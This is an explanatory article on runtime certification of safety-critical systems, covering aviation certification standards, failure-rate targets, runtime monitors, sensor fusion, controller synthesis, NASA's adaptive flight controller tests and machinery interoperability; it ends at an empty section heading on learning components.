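# Runtime certification and models at runtime: safety-critical systems that check their own safety assumptions

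## What does it take to certify a safety-critical system?

Runtime certification is a proposal to have a safety-critical system check, while it operates, some of the conditions its approval depends on. A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, such as the flight controls of an airliner, the brakes of a car or the shutdown equipment of a nuclear reactor. Engineers and authorities usually finish assessing such a system before it enters service. In *Just-in-Time Certification*, John Rushby (2007) suggested doing part of that work during operation. Other researchers have since combined this idea with "models at runtime", which are descriptions of a system that the system itself keeps and uses as it runs. Most of this research concerns aircraft, vehicles and robots.

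### Hazard, risk and certification

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. Fire in an airliner's cargo hold is a hazard even if it hurts no one. Risk combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood, and most authorities want worse outcomes to be rarer. Engineers cannot list every sequence of events that ends in an accident, so they search for hazards, the broader class of conditions that could contribute to one, because these are easier to find.

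Certification is a judgement, usually by an authority, that using a given system in a given setting poses no unacceptable risk. In *Runtime Certification*, Rushby (2008) divides the basis for this judgement into claims, evidence and argument. The claims are statements of which outcomes are bad and how much risk is acceptable. The evidence consists of results from tests, reviews and analyses, and may also include facts about the system's development, such as the developers' qualifications or the coding rules they followed. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims.

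### Following a standard or arguing a case

Industries differ in who supplies the safety argument. In aviation, software developers mostly show that they have followed a standard. From 1992 the standard was DO-178B, a set of industry guidelines that regulators accept as one route to approval. As Rushby explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011), engineers first assign the software a level, from A (catastrophic) down to E, based on the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. The level determines how many objectives the developers must meet: 66 at level A, 65 at B, 57 at C and 28 at D. The objectives cover such things as plans, reviews, tests, and records that link each requirement to its code and tests. Developers choose their own methods for meeting them. The successor, DO-178C, appeared in late 2011 and keeps the same scheme, but it allows formal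 verification (mathematical proof about a program) to replace certain kinds of test, as Moy, Ledinot and colleagues explain in *Testing or Formal Verification* (2013).

Under this arrangement, regulation supplies the claims and the developer supplies the evidence, but nobody writes down the argument connecting them. The committee that drafted the standard presumably had reasons for each objective but did not write them down. This becomes a problem when a developer wants to do something new. At level A, for instance, tests derived from the requirements must rigorously exercise the branches of the code. The obvious purpose is thorough testing, but the objective also forces developers to write very detailed requirements, because they cannot derive such tests from vague ones, and it exposes code that no requirement calls for. A developer who proposes a substitute method has to show that it meets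 the "intent" of the objective, and the method could easily serve one of these purposes but not the other two.

It is also hard to tell what the extra work at higher levels achieves. Rushby reports that analysts ran automated code-checking tools over a variety of level A and level B aircraft software and found significant numbers of anomalies, with no discernible difference between the levels. Suppliers may follow the same process for both levels and only add tests for level A, which would explain the result if those tests removed few of the anomalies the tools can detect.

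The alternative is a safety case, an explicit argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An argument that also covers other properties, such as security, is usually called an assurance case. The developer writes the safety case, and the authority or a third party evaluates it. The practice began in the United Kingdom after inquiries into disasters in the petrochemical industry. A safety case can be tailored to a particular system, so it suits new kinds of machine for which no standard exists. But it lacks the collective experience that goes into a standard, and a bad one can still be approved. After a Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found that its safety case was worthless. Standards work well where each product closely resembles the last, as airliners have tended to. A safety case has a practical advantage for checks during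 operation because it states assumptions explicitly, and a machine can check only the assumptions that someone has written down.

### From hazard to certificate

Rushby uses the example of a cargo fire, which is simple enough to follow through the whole process. Suppose a manufacturer decides to fit the hold with smoke detectors, a controller and bottles of extinguishing gas.

Work starts with hazard analysis, in which engineers ask how the fire system could fail and what would follow. It could miss a fire, release its gas when there is no fire, or send the crew a false warning that leads to a needless emergency landing. The system itself introduces the last two hazards, so the analysis has to cover them as well as the original danger of fire. The engineers then rate each failure by severity, which requires assumptions about what cargo the airlines will carry, how often it catches fire, and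 how quickly a crew will react to a warning.

The engineers derive safety goals from the hazards. These goals are requirements on the system as a whole. For example, one goal might be to detect a fire within a set time and suppress it until the aircraft lands, which involves an assumption about how far the aircraft will ever fly from a usable airport.

The safety concept then divides the goals among the system's parts. It might require two detectors, so that one can still detect a fire if the other breaks, and enough gas to fill the hold. The concept assumes that the detectors fail independently, so the engineers have to look for common causes, such as a shared power supply or a fluid leak, that could disable both.

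The next step is verification, which uses tests, reviews and analyses to establish that each part meets its requirements. This assumes that the test conditions were at least as severe as those in service. Detectors that work in clean laboratory air at room temperature may not work in a cold, dusty, vibrating hold.

The safety case collects these results into an argument, which usually relies on people as well as equipment. For example, a gas bottle can leak without anyone noticing, which is called a "latent" failure. For such failures in aircraft systems, one acceptable approach under the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks at or below 1/1,000. If bottles leak at a rate of one per 100,000 hours, someone must check them at least every 100 hours, and the safety case assumes that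 airlines will do so.

The authority examines all this and, if satisfied, issues a certificate. American civil aviation certifies only complete aircraft, engines and propellers, not a fire system or a piece of software alone, because many dangerous situations come from unexpected interactions between parts that seemed separate. In practice, developers also repeat earlier steps, since a design change can create a new hazard.

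According to the FAA guidance, an analysis is only as accurate as its assumptions, data and techniques, and applicants should identify and justify all of them. If applicants cannot validate a critical assumption, they should add extra margin to the design or analysis, or show that the conclusion still holds if the assumption is somewhat wrong. These precautions work only on assumptions that somebody has noticed. Rushby expects violated assumptions to be the main source of software failure in certified systems. Some will be oversights, some will concern events that nobody foresaw, and others will have been true at first but become false as the surroundings changed and the software did not.

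A certificate therefore covers a fixed configuration in an anticipated setting. For the FAA, the evidence should show that no catastrophic failure is expected if the manufacturer builds the aircraft to the approved design and the airline operates and maintains it by approved procedures. If the manufacturer modifies the design, it has to assess how the change affects the safety analysis. The result may be a short statement that the old analysis still applies or a large body of new work. The process does not cover a configuration that first arises after certification or a setting that the engineers did not consider.

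### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

How rare is rare enough? For large aircraft, the FAA pairs each class of failure with a probability, averaged over flight hours.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Probability per flight hour, at most on the order of |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight increase in crew workload | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
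| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, possibly a few deaths | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

The last figure, one failure in a billion flight hours, gives a number to the demand that no such failure should be expected in the whole operating life of all aircraft of one type. Rushby explains it from the size and lifetime of a fleet:

- 100 aircraft × 3,000 hours a year × 33 years ≈ 10⁷ flight hours
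- 10 systems on each aircraft × 10 potentially catastrophic failures in each system = 100 failures to guard against
- 1 ÷ (10⁷ × 100) = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each of them

The figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour historically came from a different calculation. In the 1960s, the British authority that certified Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. The authority later assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, and dividing by a hundred gives 10⁻⁹ per hour for each condition.

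Both derivations are rough. Taken literally, the fleet calculation allows one expected catastrophic failure across all hundred conditions over the life of the fleet. Rushby points out that modern types have fleets of thousands of aircraft, which fly more hours a year and stay in service longer. With a thousand aircraft and everything else unchanged, the same arithmetic gives ten expected failures. The FAA has kept the figure because the safety achieved in service has been acceptable, and does not treat it as a goal for accident rates. Meeting the figure is also not enough for certification, since the rules forbid designs in which any single failure, however unlikely, leads to catastrophe.

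Other industries state their targets differently. A reactor's shutdown system sits idle until something goes wrong, so the useful measure is its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed. A typical target for the primary protection system is 10⁻⁴.

Testing cannot show that a system meets the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, because it would take too long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, so it runs for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before failing. If testers run n copies and replace any that fail, the expected time to see r failures is 10¹⁰ × r/n hours. With one copy, the first failure would take over a million years. Ten thousand copies would shorten the wait to 114 years, but one failure would still be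 little evidence of the true rate. The aviation target is ten times looser, and one copy would still take about 114,000 years on average to fail.

Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement does not make the method practical. Butler and Finelli took data from an earlier experiment in which one program's chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as programmers removed six faults. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after they removed 23 faults, but finding the twenty-third alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered combining tests with other evidence, such as models of the system's structure and records of good engineering practice. They concluded that this raises the level of dependability that engineers can demonstrate,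 but not far enough. Rushby puts the practical limit of accurate measurement for software at about 10⁻³.

So the target is a failure rate, while most of the evidence for aircraft software is evidence of correctness, and developers simply produce more of it at the higher levels. Rushby connects the two through the idea of "perfect" software, meaning software that will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. The chance of failure is then no more than

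P(software is imperfect) × P(it fails, if imperfect).

Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect, set the first factor to 1, and ask for enough random testing to bring the second below about 10⁻³. Aircraft certification instead assumes that imperfect software will fail, so it relies entirely on making the first factor small. Rushby doubts that the DO-178B process gets that factor down to 10⁻⁹. Incidents in service suggest a failure rate nearer 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse. If the heavy testing of complete aircraft accounts for a factor of 10⁻³, the process itself contributes only about 10⁻⁴. The estimate is loose, and Rushby admits to questionable simplifications, such as treating rates per hour as probabilities per demand. Still, the gap of several orders of magnitude is a good reason not to read 10⁻⁹ as a measured property of any program.

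### Monitors and systems that change

Everything described so far happens at design time, before a system enters use. Runtime is the period when it is operating. A monitor is a component that observes a running system and reports whether a stated property holds. In the cargo hold, a monitor might measure the pressure in the gas bottles and warn the crew when it drops, so the aircraft itself would check what was previously an assumption about maintenance.

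Three kinds of system are hard to cover with a certificate that assumes a fixed configuration in an anticipated setting. An adaptive system changes its structure or behaviour while running, as a flight controller does if it reworks its control rules after damage to a wing. An open system connects while operating to other systems that its makers did not know in advance, such as a tractor that may take steering commands from another company's baler. A learning-enabled system has at least one component that learned its behaviour from data instead of following a programmer's instructions, such as a camera system that learned to recognise pedestrians from example images.

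## What does it mean to move certification into operation?

By 2007, many safety-critical systems got their final configuration only when they were installed or loaded, and some could reconfigure themselves in use. In *Just-in-Time Certification*, Rushby proposed moving parts of certification to these later stages. Those parts are automated calculations, because steps that require human judgement cannot run on board. He focused on formal analysis of "models", meaning machine-readable descriptions of a component and its safety requirements. He described several versions of the idea, each leaving more of the work to the running system than the one before.

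### Checking configurations and interactions

The most modest version checks a configuration just before the system adopts it. Modern airliners run many functions on shared computers. A configuration file sets the number of partitions (walled-off shares of a computer), the memory and processor time for each, the software to load and the channels between partitions. In 2007 such a file could run to 50,000 lines. One mistake can disrupt many functions at once. Testing is difficult because there are many possible configurations and any one system may configure itself only once.

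If there were only one configuration, engineers would check it against the requirements. Rushby suggests automating that check and running it at loading time, when it has to cover only the configuration about to be loaded. A failed check at this point also does little harm, because the aircraft is still on the ground.

The next version monitors behaviour. Suppose a non-critical maintenance program writes to memory that the flight controls also use. To keep the memory consistent, the program must follow a protocol of requesting access, writing, and then releasing the memory. Engineers could prove before use that the program always follows the protocol, or they could generate a monitor from the protocol's description and have it block any interaction that breaks the rules. Rushby argues that the techniques for generating such a monitor are very similar to those of formal verification and equally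 trustworthy.

He expected little controversy, since researchers in runtime verification already generated monitors automatically from formal descriptions of properties. Pike, Wegmann and colleagues, for example, designed a language and compiler called Copilot for systems with hard deadlines and generated monitors for two avionics case studies. Blocking protects the shared memory but does not make the maintenance program work, so the approach suits functions that the aircraft can do without.

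The designers of a message sender normally know how the receiver will behave and build that knowledge in, but they can't do this when the components first connect in operation. Rushby proposes that each component publish a model of its behaviour and of what it needs to operate safely. Other components could use the models to check that they are compatible, or to generate monitors and adapters at runtime. The model has to change when the component does, so a partly broken component would publish a weaker model than a fully working one.

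He gives the example of collision warnings between aircraft. Radar-based systems give false alarms because they have no information about the other aircraft's intended route. A future system could read the other aircraft's flight plan, or even its current autopilot settings, and use these to decide how to respond.

This creates a new hazard, since the published model may be false. Security checks should catch an enemy aircraft that broadcasts misleading data, but a faulty component can also publish a false model. One remedy is to trust a component only if its maker has shown that the component publishes accurate models as it degrades and finally fails cleanly. Another is to compare the models of several redundant components.

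### Three sensors, one of them faulty

Rushby uses sensors, whose models can be as simple as two numbers, to illustrate how models are compared. A working temperature sensor publishes an interval that contains the true temperature. The interval is narrow in good conditions, wider in difficult ones, and infinite if the sensor has detected its own failure. A faulty sensor may publish an interval that does not contain the true temperature.

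Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, gave a method for combining intervals from n sensors, where each working sensor's interval contains the true value and at most f sensors are faulty. The method finds the smallest and largest values that lie in at least n − f of the intervals and returns the range between them. At least n − f sensors are working, so the true value lies in at least n − f intervals and must fall within that range.

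With three sensors and at most one fault, the method looks for values that at least two sensors allow. Suppose the true temperature is 21 degrees and sensor C is faulty.

| Fault in C | Sensor A | Sensor B | Sensor C | Combined interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the truth | 18 to 22 | 20 to 24 | 30 to 31 | 20 to 22 |
| Wrong, but close to B | 18 to 22 | 20 to 24 | 23 to 26 | 20 to 24 |
| Uselessly wide | 18 to 22 | 20 to 24 | 0 to 100 | 18 to 24 |

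When C is far off, the combined interval is narrower than those of A and B. C's interval does not touch it, so C must be faulty and the system can exclude it. When C is close to B, the intervals of A and C do not overlap, so one of the two sensors must be faulty. B's interval overlaps both, so there is no way to tell which one to reject. The method allows for either being faulty, so the combined interval includes values between 22 and 23 that only B allows and that cannot be correct. When C is uselessly wide, the combined interval still contains the true value but is less precise than either working sensor.

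Rushby (2002) explains in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval* that the fused interval contains the true value whenever no more than f sensors are faulty. His figure of 2f + 1 sensors for f faults concerns the precision of that interval. With only two sensors and one possible fault, the method returns everything from the lowest bound to the highest, so a faulty sensor can widen the result without limit. With three sensors, the result is never wider than the widest of the three intervals, but that interval may come from the faulty sensor. To guarantee a result no wider than the interval of some working sensor, fewer than a third of the sensors may be faulty, so tolerating one fault takes four sensors.

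The method's output can also jump. If C's interval drifts from 24.1–27 to 24–27, it begins to touch B's, and the combined interval widens from 20–22 to 20–24. This sudden change could pass through the control software and jolt the equipment. In 2001, Schmid and Schossmaier proposed a variant that takes the (f + 1)th largest lower bound and the (f + 1)th smallest upper bound. It gives 20–24 both before and after the drift, so it is steadier but somewhat less precise.

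Rushby used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that Marzullo's interval always contains the true value. The system calculates the interval in operation, but the proof that justifies trusting it and the assumption about the number of faults both come from design time. If B and C share a defect and publish 30 to 32 and 31 to 33, the method returns 31 to 32 and rejects A, the only working sensor. Engineers still have to argue that two sensors will not fail together, just as they did for the smoke detectors in the cargo hold. Rushby suspected that a safety case built on intervals would be more robust than one for the complicated rules then in use, which select a middle value, but he did not compare them.

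### Synthesising a controller

In the most ambitious version, the system works out its own control rules while running. Engineers can treat this task, called controller synthesis, as a game in which the controller must maintain a required property whatever its surroundings do. A state is "winning" if it satisfies the property and, for every possible move by the surroundings, the controller has a reply that leads to another winning state.

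For example, a fuel tank might hold four units and be required never to fall below one. Each minute the engine burns either nothing or two units, and the controller can then pump in up to two. Levels 3 and 4 are winning because the controller can always replace what the engine burned before the next minute begins. Level 2 meets the requirement now but is losing, because the engine may empty the tank before the controller can refill it. A synthesis program finds the winning states and how the controller should respond in each.

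Real systems have vastly more states, and Rushby calls the amount of computation the search needs formidable. He suggests methods that need less computation for when time is short. The system could choose among strategies prepared in advance, or start from a safe default strategy and use the available time to look for improvements. Robot planners had already succeeded with a simpler method, in which the robot assumes that its surroundings will behave as its plan requires, monitors what happens and makes a new plan if they do not. He also lists synthesis methods that scale to larger problems among the research still to do.

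When a controller is synthesised at runtime, engineers still have to show at design time that each component publishes models consistent with its actual behaviour, that the models components assume of one another agree with those they receive, and that all the models together satisfy the safety claims. The controller does not exist yet at that stage, so the case for its safety depends on the models and the synthesis method being sound.

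Some theorem provers output a proof that a separate program can check, and Rushby suggests that a synthesis program could do the same for each controller it produces. The system would then use the controller only if the proof passed. In his view, such a proof would be a certificate in the true sense of "just-in-time certification". Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so engineers could concentrate on making a small checker trustworthy and worry less about errors in the large program that searches for controllers.

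### Why trust a calculation made in flight?

Rushby gives two reasons for thinking that this could be safe. One is that engineers already trust automated tools to analyse a design before use, so they could trust the same techniques to monitor or synthesise behaviour during use. The mathematics is the same, but the circumstances differ. Before a system enters service, a proof is usually one piece of evidence among several, and engineers have time to notice if it conflicts with a test. If the tool fails to finish, they can simplify the problem or try another tool. A running aircraft may have to act on the result almost at once, and it must do something even if the tool has produced no result.

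Rushby saw part of this difficulty. In slides for an April 2008 talk, *Safety Cases for Certification*, he warned that runtime assurance "might put too many eggs in one basket" and proposed combining it with other kinds of evidence. He also accepted that a proof may contain a flaw, which a different proof might expose. But he cautioned against assuming that different methods fail independently, because separately written versions of the same program had not done so.

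A sound tool also does not protect against a wrong description of what is dangerous. On 12 May 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a major upset. The display system had a check that treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and it reset a data bus. The roll rate was real, and the pilots lost their instrument displays during the recovery. A monitor generated without error from the same rule would have had the same effect.

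Rushby's other reason is that a check in operation has fewer cases to examine. Analysis at design time has to anticipate every state the system could reach, while a check in operation needs to consider only the states reachable from the present one, and perhaps only for a limited time ahead. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014), in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, applied this reasoning to factory robots that learn tasks by watching people. The monitor has to check only what such a robot is doing now, rather than the huge number of things it might do.

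This saves work, but it depends on knowing the present state, and therefore on the sensors. A short lookahead can also miss a state from which the controller can no longer prevent a failure. Suppose the pump in the fuel example can add only one unit a minute. Starting from a full tank, two minutes of heavy burning leave the level at 2, and every state up to then is acceptable. A third such minute empties the tank, and the controller could not have prevented it. A program that looked two minutes ahead would have found no problem. One solution is to accept a plan only if it ends in a state where a proven fallback, a simpler or safer behaviour, is still available.

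The timing of the discovery also matters. A problem found at design time leads to a redesign, and one found at loading time keeps the aircraft on the ground. Finding a problem in flight helps only if the aircraft can still do something safe. Rushby's reasons therefore support the configuration check much better than they support synthesis in flight.

### The safety case as a source of checks

The 2007 proposal left open which properties a system should monitor. In *Runtime Certification* (2008), Rushby proposed taking them from the assurance case, which he described as the main novelty of his approach. He expected little benefit from monitoring the software's own requirements, because developers of critical software already test thoroughly against them and a system can fail even when each unit of its software meets its requirements. An assurance case covers the safety of the whole system,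 so its claims are more likely than those requirements to be violated when something is wrong.

To make the case usable by a machine, Rushby writes its elements as theorems of the form

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R.

This means that if assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold, the design S provably satisfies the requirement R. Doubts that a human assessor might express with words like "presumably" are listed as assumptions, and engineers can then examine each one. They might support it with further evidence, ask what would follow if it were false, or have the running system check it. Rushby considers monitoring for violated assumptions, departures from normal behaviour and violations of safety properties themselves.

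Rushby was thinking mainly of adaptive systems. In *Certifying for the Unexpected*, a talk from the same year, he reasoned that because such systems move some of their design to runtime, some of the assurance case should perhaps move too. But the 2008 paper does not propose replacing pre-deployment assurance with runtime methods. Rushby thought traditional methods had become good enough that accidents were rare in the conditions engineers had anticipated. Attention had turned to keeping control in unanticipated conditions, such as major structural damage to an aircraft. Monitoring would help detect those conditions and check that an attempted recovery did not itself break a safety rule.

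### Precursors

Much of this machinery is older than the proposal, and some of it comes from computer security. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. The report described a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

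- nobody can tamper with it
- it checks every access, without exception
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely

According to Anderson, there is no basis for certifying the system as secure unless the last requirement is met. One Honeywell operating system of the time was too large, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and suspended some of its checks while running its own privileged code. The report also required that tools used to build secure software, such as compilers, either be certified free of hidden trapdoors or produce output that can be checked independently. Rushby's checkable proof applies much the same principle to synthesis.

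Recovery blocks, from the 1970s, specify what a system does after a check fails. The programmer supplies a main version of a routine and one or more alternates. If the main version's result fails a test, the system restores its earlier state and tries an alternate. The alternates may offer a reduced service, and engineers can verify the last one to guarantee a safe minimum level of service.

Security engineers often put their checks in a "kernel", a small and relatively simple component that guarantees the security of the whole system. In *Kernels for Safety?*, Rushby (1989) asked whether a kernel could guarantee safety in the same way. He concluded that it can guarantee the absence of certain "faults of commission", in which a system does something it should not. For example, a kernel might stop a program from opening a cargo door in flight. It is much less suited to preventing faults of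 omission, such as a program never lowering the landing gear.

### Three meanings of runtime certification

The phrase "runtime certification" can refer to at least three arrangements, which differ in who makes the decision and when.

The most conventional way to move certification into operation is for the authority to approve a system before use, examining its runtime monitor as part of the design. This is the closest to what Rushby meant in 2008, when he "somewhat provocatively" used the name "runtime certification" for certification in which monitoring supplies some of the evidence. His follow-up paper, *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems*, develops one case, in which an adaptive flight controller stays inactive until a monitor derived from the safety case shows that the ordinary controls are no longer adequate.

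Rushby thinks an authority might relax its concerns about the adaptive controller, since an aircraft that needs it would probably crash without it. But the authority would be extremely concerned about the switch, because a false alarm could put a healthy aircraft under an unpredictable controller. The reliability of the arrangement depends heavily on the monitor, and the monitor comes from the safety case, so people need unusually high confidence in the case.

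The phrase can also mean using evidence from operation to keep an existing approval valid. In the cargo hold, the 100-hour check of the gas bottles depended on an assumed leak rate. If pressure monitors across the fleet show that bottles leak five times more often than assumed, the FAA rule calls for a check every 20 hours instead. Rushby similarly suggests that aircraft log unusual software behaviour so that engineers can find cases they tested or documented poorly. Here the system collects the evidence, but people decide whether the approval still stands, and they can take weeks to decide.

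In the most radical sense, moving certification into operation means that the system issues its own approval. It checks a new configuration, or the proof for a newly synthesised controller, and goes ahead without human approval if the check passes. Even then, people have made most of the decision beforehand by writing the safety requirements, validating the models and accepting the checking program. The system only determines whether a particular case meets their conditions. It does not judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which is a judgement an authority makes. Rushby writes in the 2008 paper that certification is ultimately a human judgement, and perhaps one that engineers should not try to mechanise completely.

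## Why were these ideas taken up for adaptive and learning systems?

NASA funded part of Rushby's work on runtime certification through a programme to develop flight controls that adapt after an aircraft is damaged. His three-year project began in January 2008, alongside a grant from the US National Science Foundation for just-in-time certification. Other researchers later took up similar ideas for machines that connect to one another while in use, and then for components that learn from data.

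### Software for damage nobody anticipated

In the programme's plan, *Integrated Resilient Aircraft Control* (2007), NASA counted at least eight transport aircraft accidents between 1977 and 2005 that involved significant damage to the airframe or control surfaces and killed 1,114 people in total. NASA hoped an adaptive controller could keep such an aircraft stable and help the pilot land it. It also acknowledged that no controller can help if the remaining control surfaces and engines cannot produce the forces needed, so some of those aircraft may have been impossible to save.

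Conventional flight software already adjusts to changing conditions through "gain scheduling". Engineers can work out and test control settings in advance for many combinations of speed, altitude and aircraft configuration, and the computer selects the right set in flight. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, explains that this fails for damage because a wing can lose any amount of its surface, so the list of conditions would be infinite. A learning controller instead works out its settings during the flight from how the aircraft responds.

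The FAA had not certified any adaptive controller for civil airspace by 2008. Some software developers argued that existing methods could satisfy every guideline in DO-178B. Jacklin, an engineer at NASA, agreed that most of the guidelines were no harder to meet for adaptive software, but he marked six of 25 topics as more difficult, including defining requirements and choosing test cases. A developer could write documents on all six, but neither the developer nor the FAA could easily judge whether they were adequate, because there was no earlier approval to compare them with.

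Engineers also faced technical difficulties. A mathematical proof that a controller is stable relies on a model of the aircraft, so it may not hold once the aircraft is damaged. Even when it does hold, it shows that the controller will eventually settle but not how soon, and a controller that learns too slowly is useless in an emergency. Simulation can cover only a small part of the possibilities. Testing every combination of just five values for each of ten parameters would take 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, runs.

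Continued learning can also make a controller worse after it has removed most of the error in the aircraft's response. The remaining error is largely sensor noise, and learning from that noise can degrade the controller's settings. A controller might therefore pass a short test and deteriorate later in the flight.

For these reasons NASA expected certification to require monitoring of the adaptive controls in flight, as it already did for conventional ones. The plan set a target of detecting 99% of failures in simulation with less than 1% false positives, and a later target of predicting a loss of stability within two seconds under experimental conditions. These targets were demanding for a new technique but might still be too weak for an airliner. If severe damage occurred on one flight in a million and the monitor raised a false alarm on one flight in a hundred, there would be about 10,000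 false alarms for every real emergency.

Rushby's 2007 proposal responded to a trend in which developers settle the final form of software later and later. In *How Do We Certify for the Unexpected?*, Rushby (2008) treated damage as an extreme case of this trend. Under DO-178B, developers show that the finished software exactly matches a description already analysed for safety, but an adaptive controller has no finished form to compare. Rushby therefore proposed analysing whether the software preserves safety. This condition is weaker than an exact match, but it can remain meaningful while the software changes.

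This is a good argument for checking something in flight, but it doesn't show whether an adequate check exists. NASA already had some experience with that question.

### Neural networks on an F-15

NASA flew successive versions of an adaptive controller on a modified F-15 fighter in 1999, 2006 and 2008, according to Bosworth (2009), in *Integrated Resilient Aircraft Control Project*. In the 2006 version, a conventional program used a simplified model of the aircraft to calculate how far to move each control surface. If the aircraft did not respond as intended, a neural network added a correction. The network adjusted its weights, the numbers that determine its output, up to 80 times a second until the error became small.

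*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes tests in which the flight computer froze the left stabilator, one of two moving tail surfaces that provide most of the control in pitch and roll. Pulling back on the stick then produced half the usual pitching force and rolled the aircraft. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft, first with everything working, then with the simulated failure, and then with the failure and the network switched on. The network generally improved the pitch response, but the pilots experienced a tendency towards roll oscillations, in which a pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforce each other.

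NASA researchers also built the Confidence Tool, a runtime check on the network that Gupta and Schumann describe in *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*. It uses the network's weights and past training data to calculate a band around each output. If the errors are normally distributed, the correct output has a 95% probability of lying inside the band. A narrow band means that the network has settled on a correction.

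In simulation, the band widened briefly after a pilot's command and narrowed as the network adapted. It became much wider when a control surface jammed. In the most severe case, close to the limit of stability, the output oscillated widely and confidence was very low. The team also tested the tool on the F-15. Jacklin (2006) showed in *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that, for a simulated two-degree stabilator failure, the tool gave high confidence while control errors were small.

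These results suggest that the tool could detect when a network was working poorly, but they do not show how often it would fail to do so. The assumption that errors are normally distributed is also least reliable after unfamiliar damage. Finally, the tool assessed only the network. A roll oscillation also involves the pilot, so a network could settle on a correction that still made the aircraft hard to fly.

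Another set of checks protected the aircraft if the network failed outright. The network ran on a single processor with no backup, so the engineers mainly feared a "hardover", a sudden command that drives a control surface to its limit and holds it there. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes a monitor that returned the aircraft to its conventional controls when any measurement left a permitted range. In a simulated hardover, the monitor switched the network off at 6 g, as intended, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. In a similar test in roll, the monitor never acted because the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit.

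The engineers then added a monitor that checked the network's commands instead of the aircraft's response. It let the commands change quickly within a moving window but intervened if they persisted in one direction. This limited the aircraft to about 2.3 g. In some simulations of the largest failures, however, the monitor switched the network off almost immediately, when the aircraft most needed it. The engineers dealt with those cases by replaying the stick movements of a human pilot, who could compensate for the reduced stability. The monitors therefore needed the same cycle of testing and redesign as the controller.

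### A tractor and a baler

Engineers know the original design of a damaged machine, but some machines exist only once a user connects their parts. A farmer might buy a tractor from one company and, from another, a baler, which gathers cut hay and presses it into bales. Both follow a common communication standard, so the baler can control the tractor's steering and speed. Each company has assessed its own product, but nobody has analysed the hazards of using them together.

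Manufacturers currently deal with this by examining specific pairs of machines. Fifty tractor models and 200 implements make 10,000 pairs, and a software update to one tractor model means examining 200 of them again. The number of combinations grows much faster when more than two machines work together. There is also no safety engineer responsible for the whole combination. An airliner's manufacturer is responsible for the whole aircraft, but a tractor and baler are connected by a farmer, who isn't trained to assess their safety.

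Like the configuration check at loading time, a check at connection time has to cover only the two machines in the farmyard. The farmer can wait while the machines compare their safety requirements, and can even do some checks by hand. Cars that coordinate at a crossroads face a harder task because they must finish the check while moving and without human help.

But the number of combinations does not by itself make a runtime comparison necessary. The industry could agree in advance on limits for every implement, such as a maximum speed that it may request, and each company could certify its own product against those limits without anyone checking each pair. A runtime comparison needs much the same agreement, because manufacturers have to describe their machines' requirements in the same terms, and someone must first work out what can go wrong when any baler steers any tractor. The comparison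 also does not settle who is responsible if its result is wrong.

A runtime check can allow better performance than fixed limits. A fixed limit that is safe for every baler on every tractor has to suit the worst pair, so it limits the performance of all the others.

### What the worst case costs

The same reasoning applies to a single machine. Weiss and Trapp (2019) argue in *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems* that established methods would force designers to make such strict worst-case assumptions that nobody could develop autonomous systems at reasonable cost. They propose that the system assess its current risk and adjust its performance to match.

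A braking calculation shows how much might be at stake. A vehicle moving at speed v that slows at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. Suppose that its sensors can see 50 metres ahead, and ignore the time it takes to react:

- on a dry road, with a = 8 m/s², it can stop within 50 metres from about 28 m/s (102 km/h)
- on a slippery road, with a = 2 m/s², it can stop within 50 metres from only about 14 m/s (51 km/h)

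If the designers fix one speed limit for all conditions, the vehicle has to stay at 51 km/h even on dry roads. A vehicle that can measure the road's grip can go twice as fast when the road is dry. Similarly, an agricultural machine could safely work to less strict requirements on a flat, dry field than on a wet slope.

This is an economic motive, and it can work against safety. Unlike the fixed limit, the adjustable limit is safe only if the vehicle measures the state of the road correctly. If the slippery road is measured as dry, the vehicle will travel at 102 km/h and need 200 metres to stop, four times as far as it can see. Designers who use the adjustable limit therefore give up some margin and rely on a sensor instead, and the safety case has to show that the sensor is good enough. Human drivers already make this exchange when they slow down in the rain. An automated vehicle has no driver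 to do so, so its designers have to choose between the permanent limit and the measurement.

### Components that learn from data

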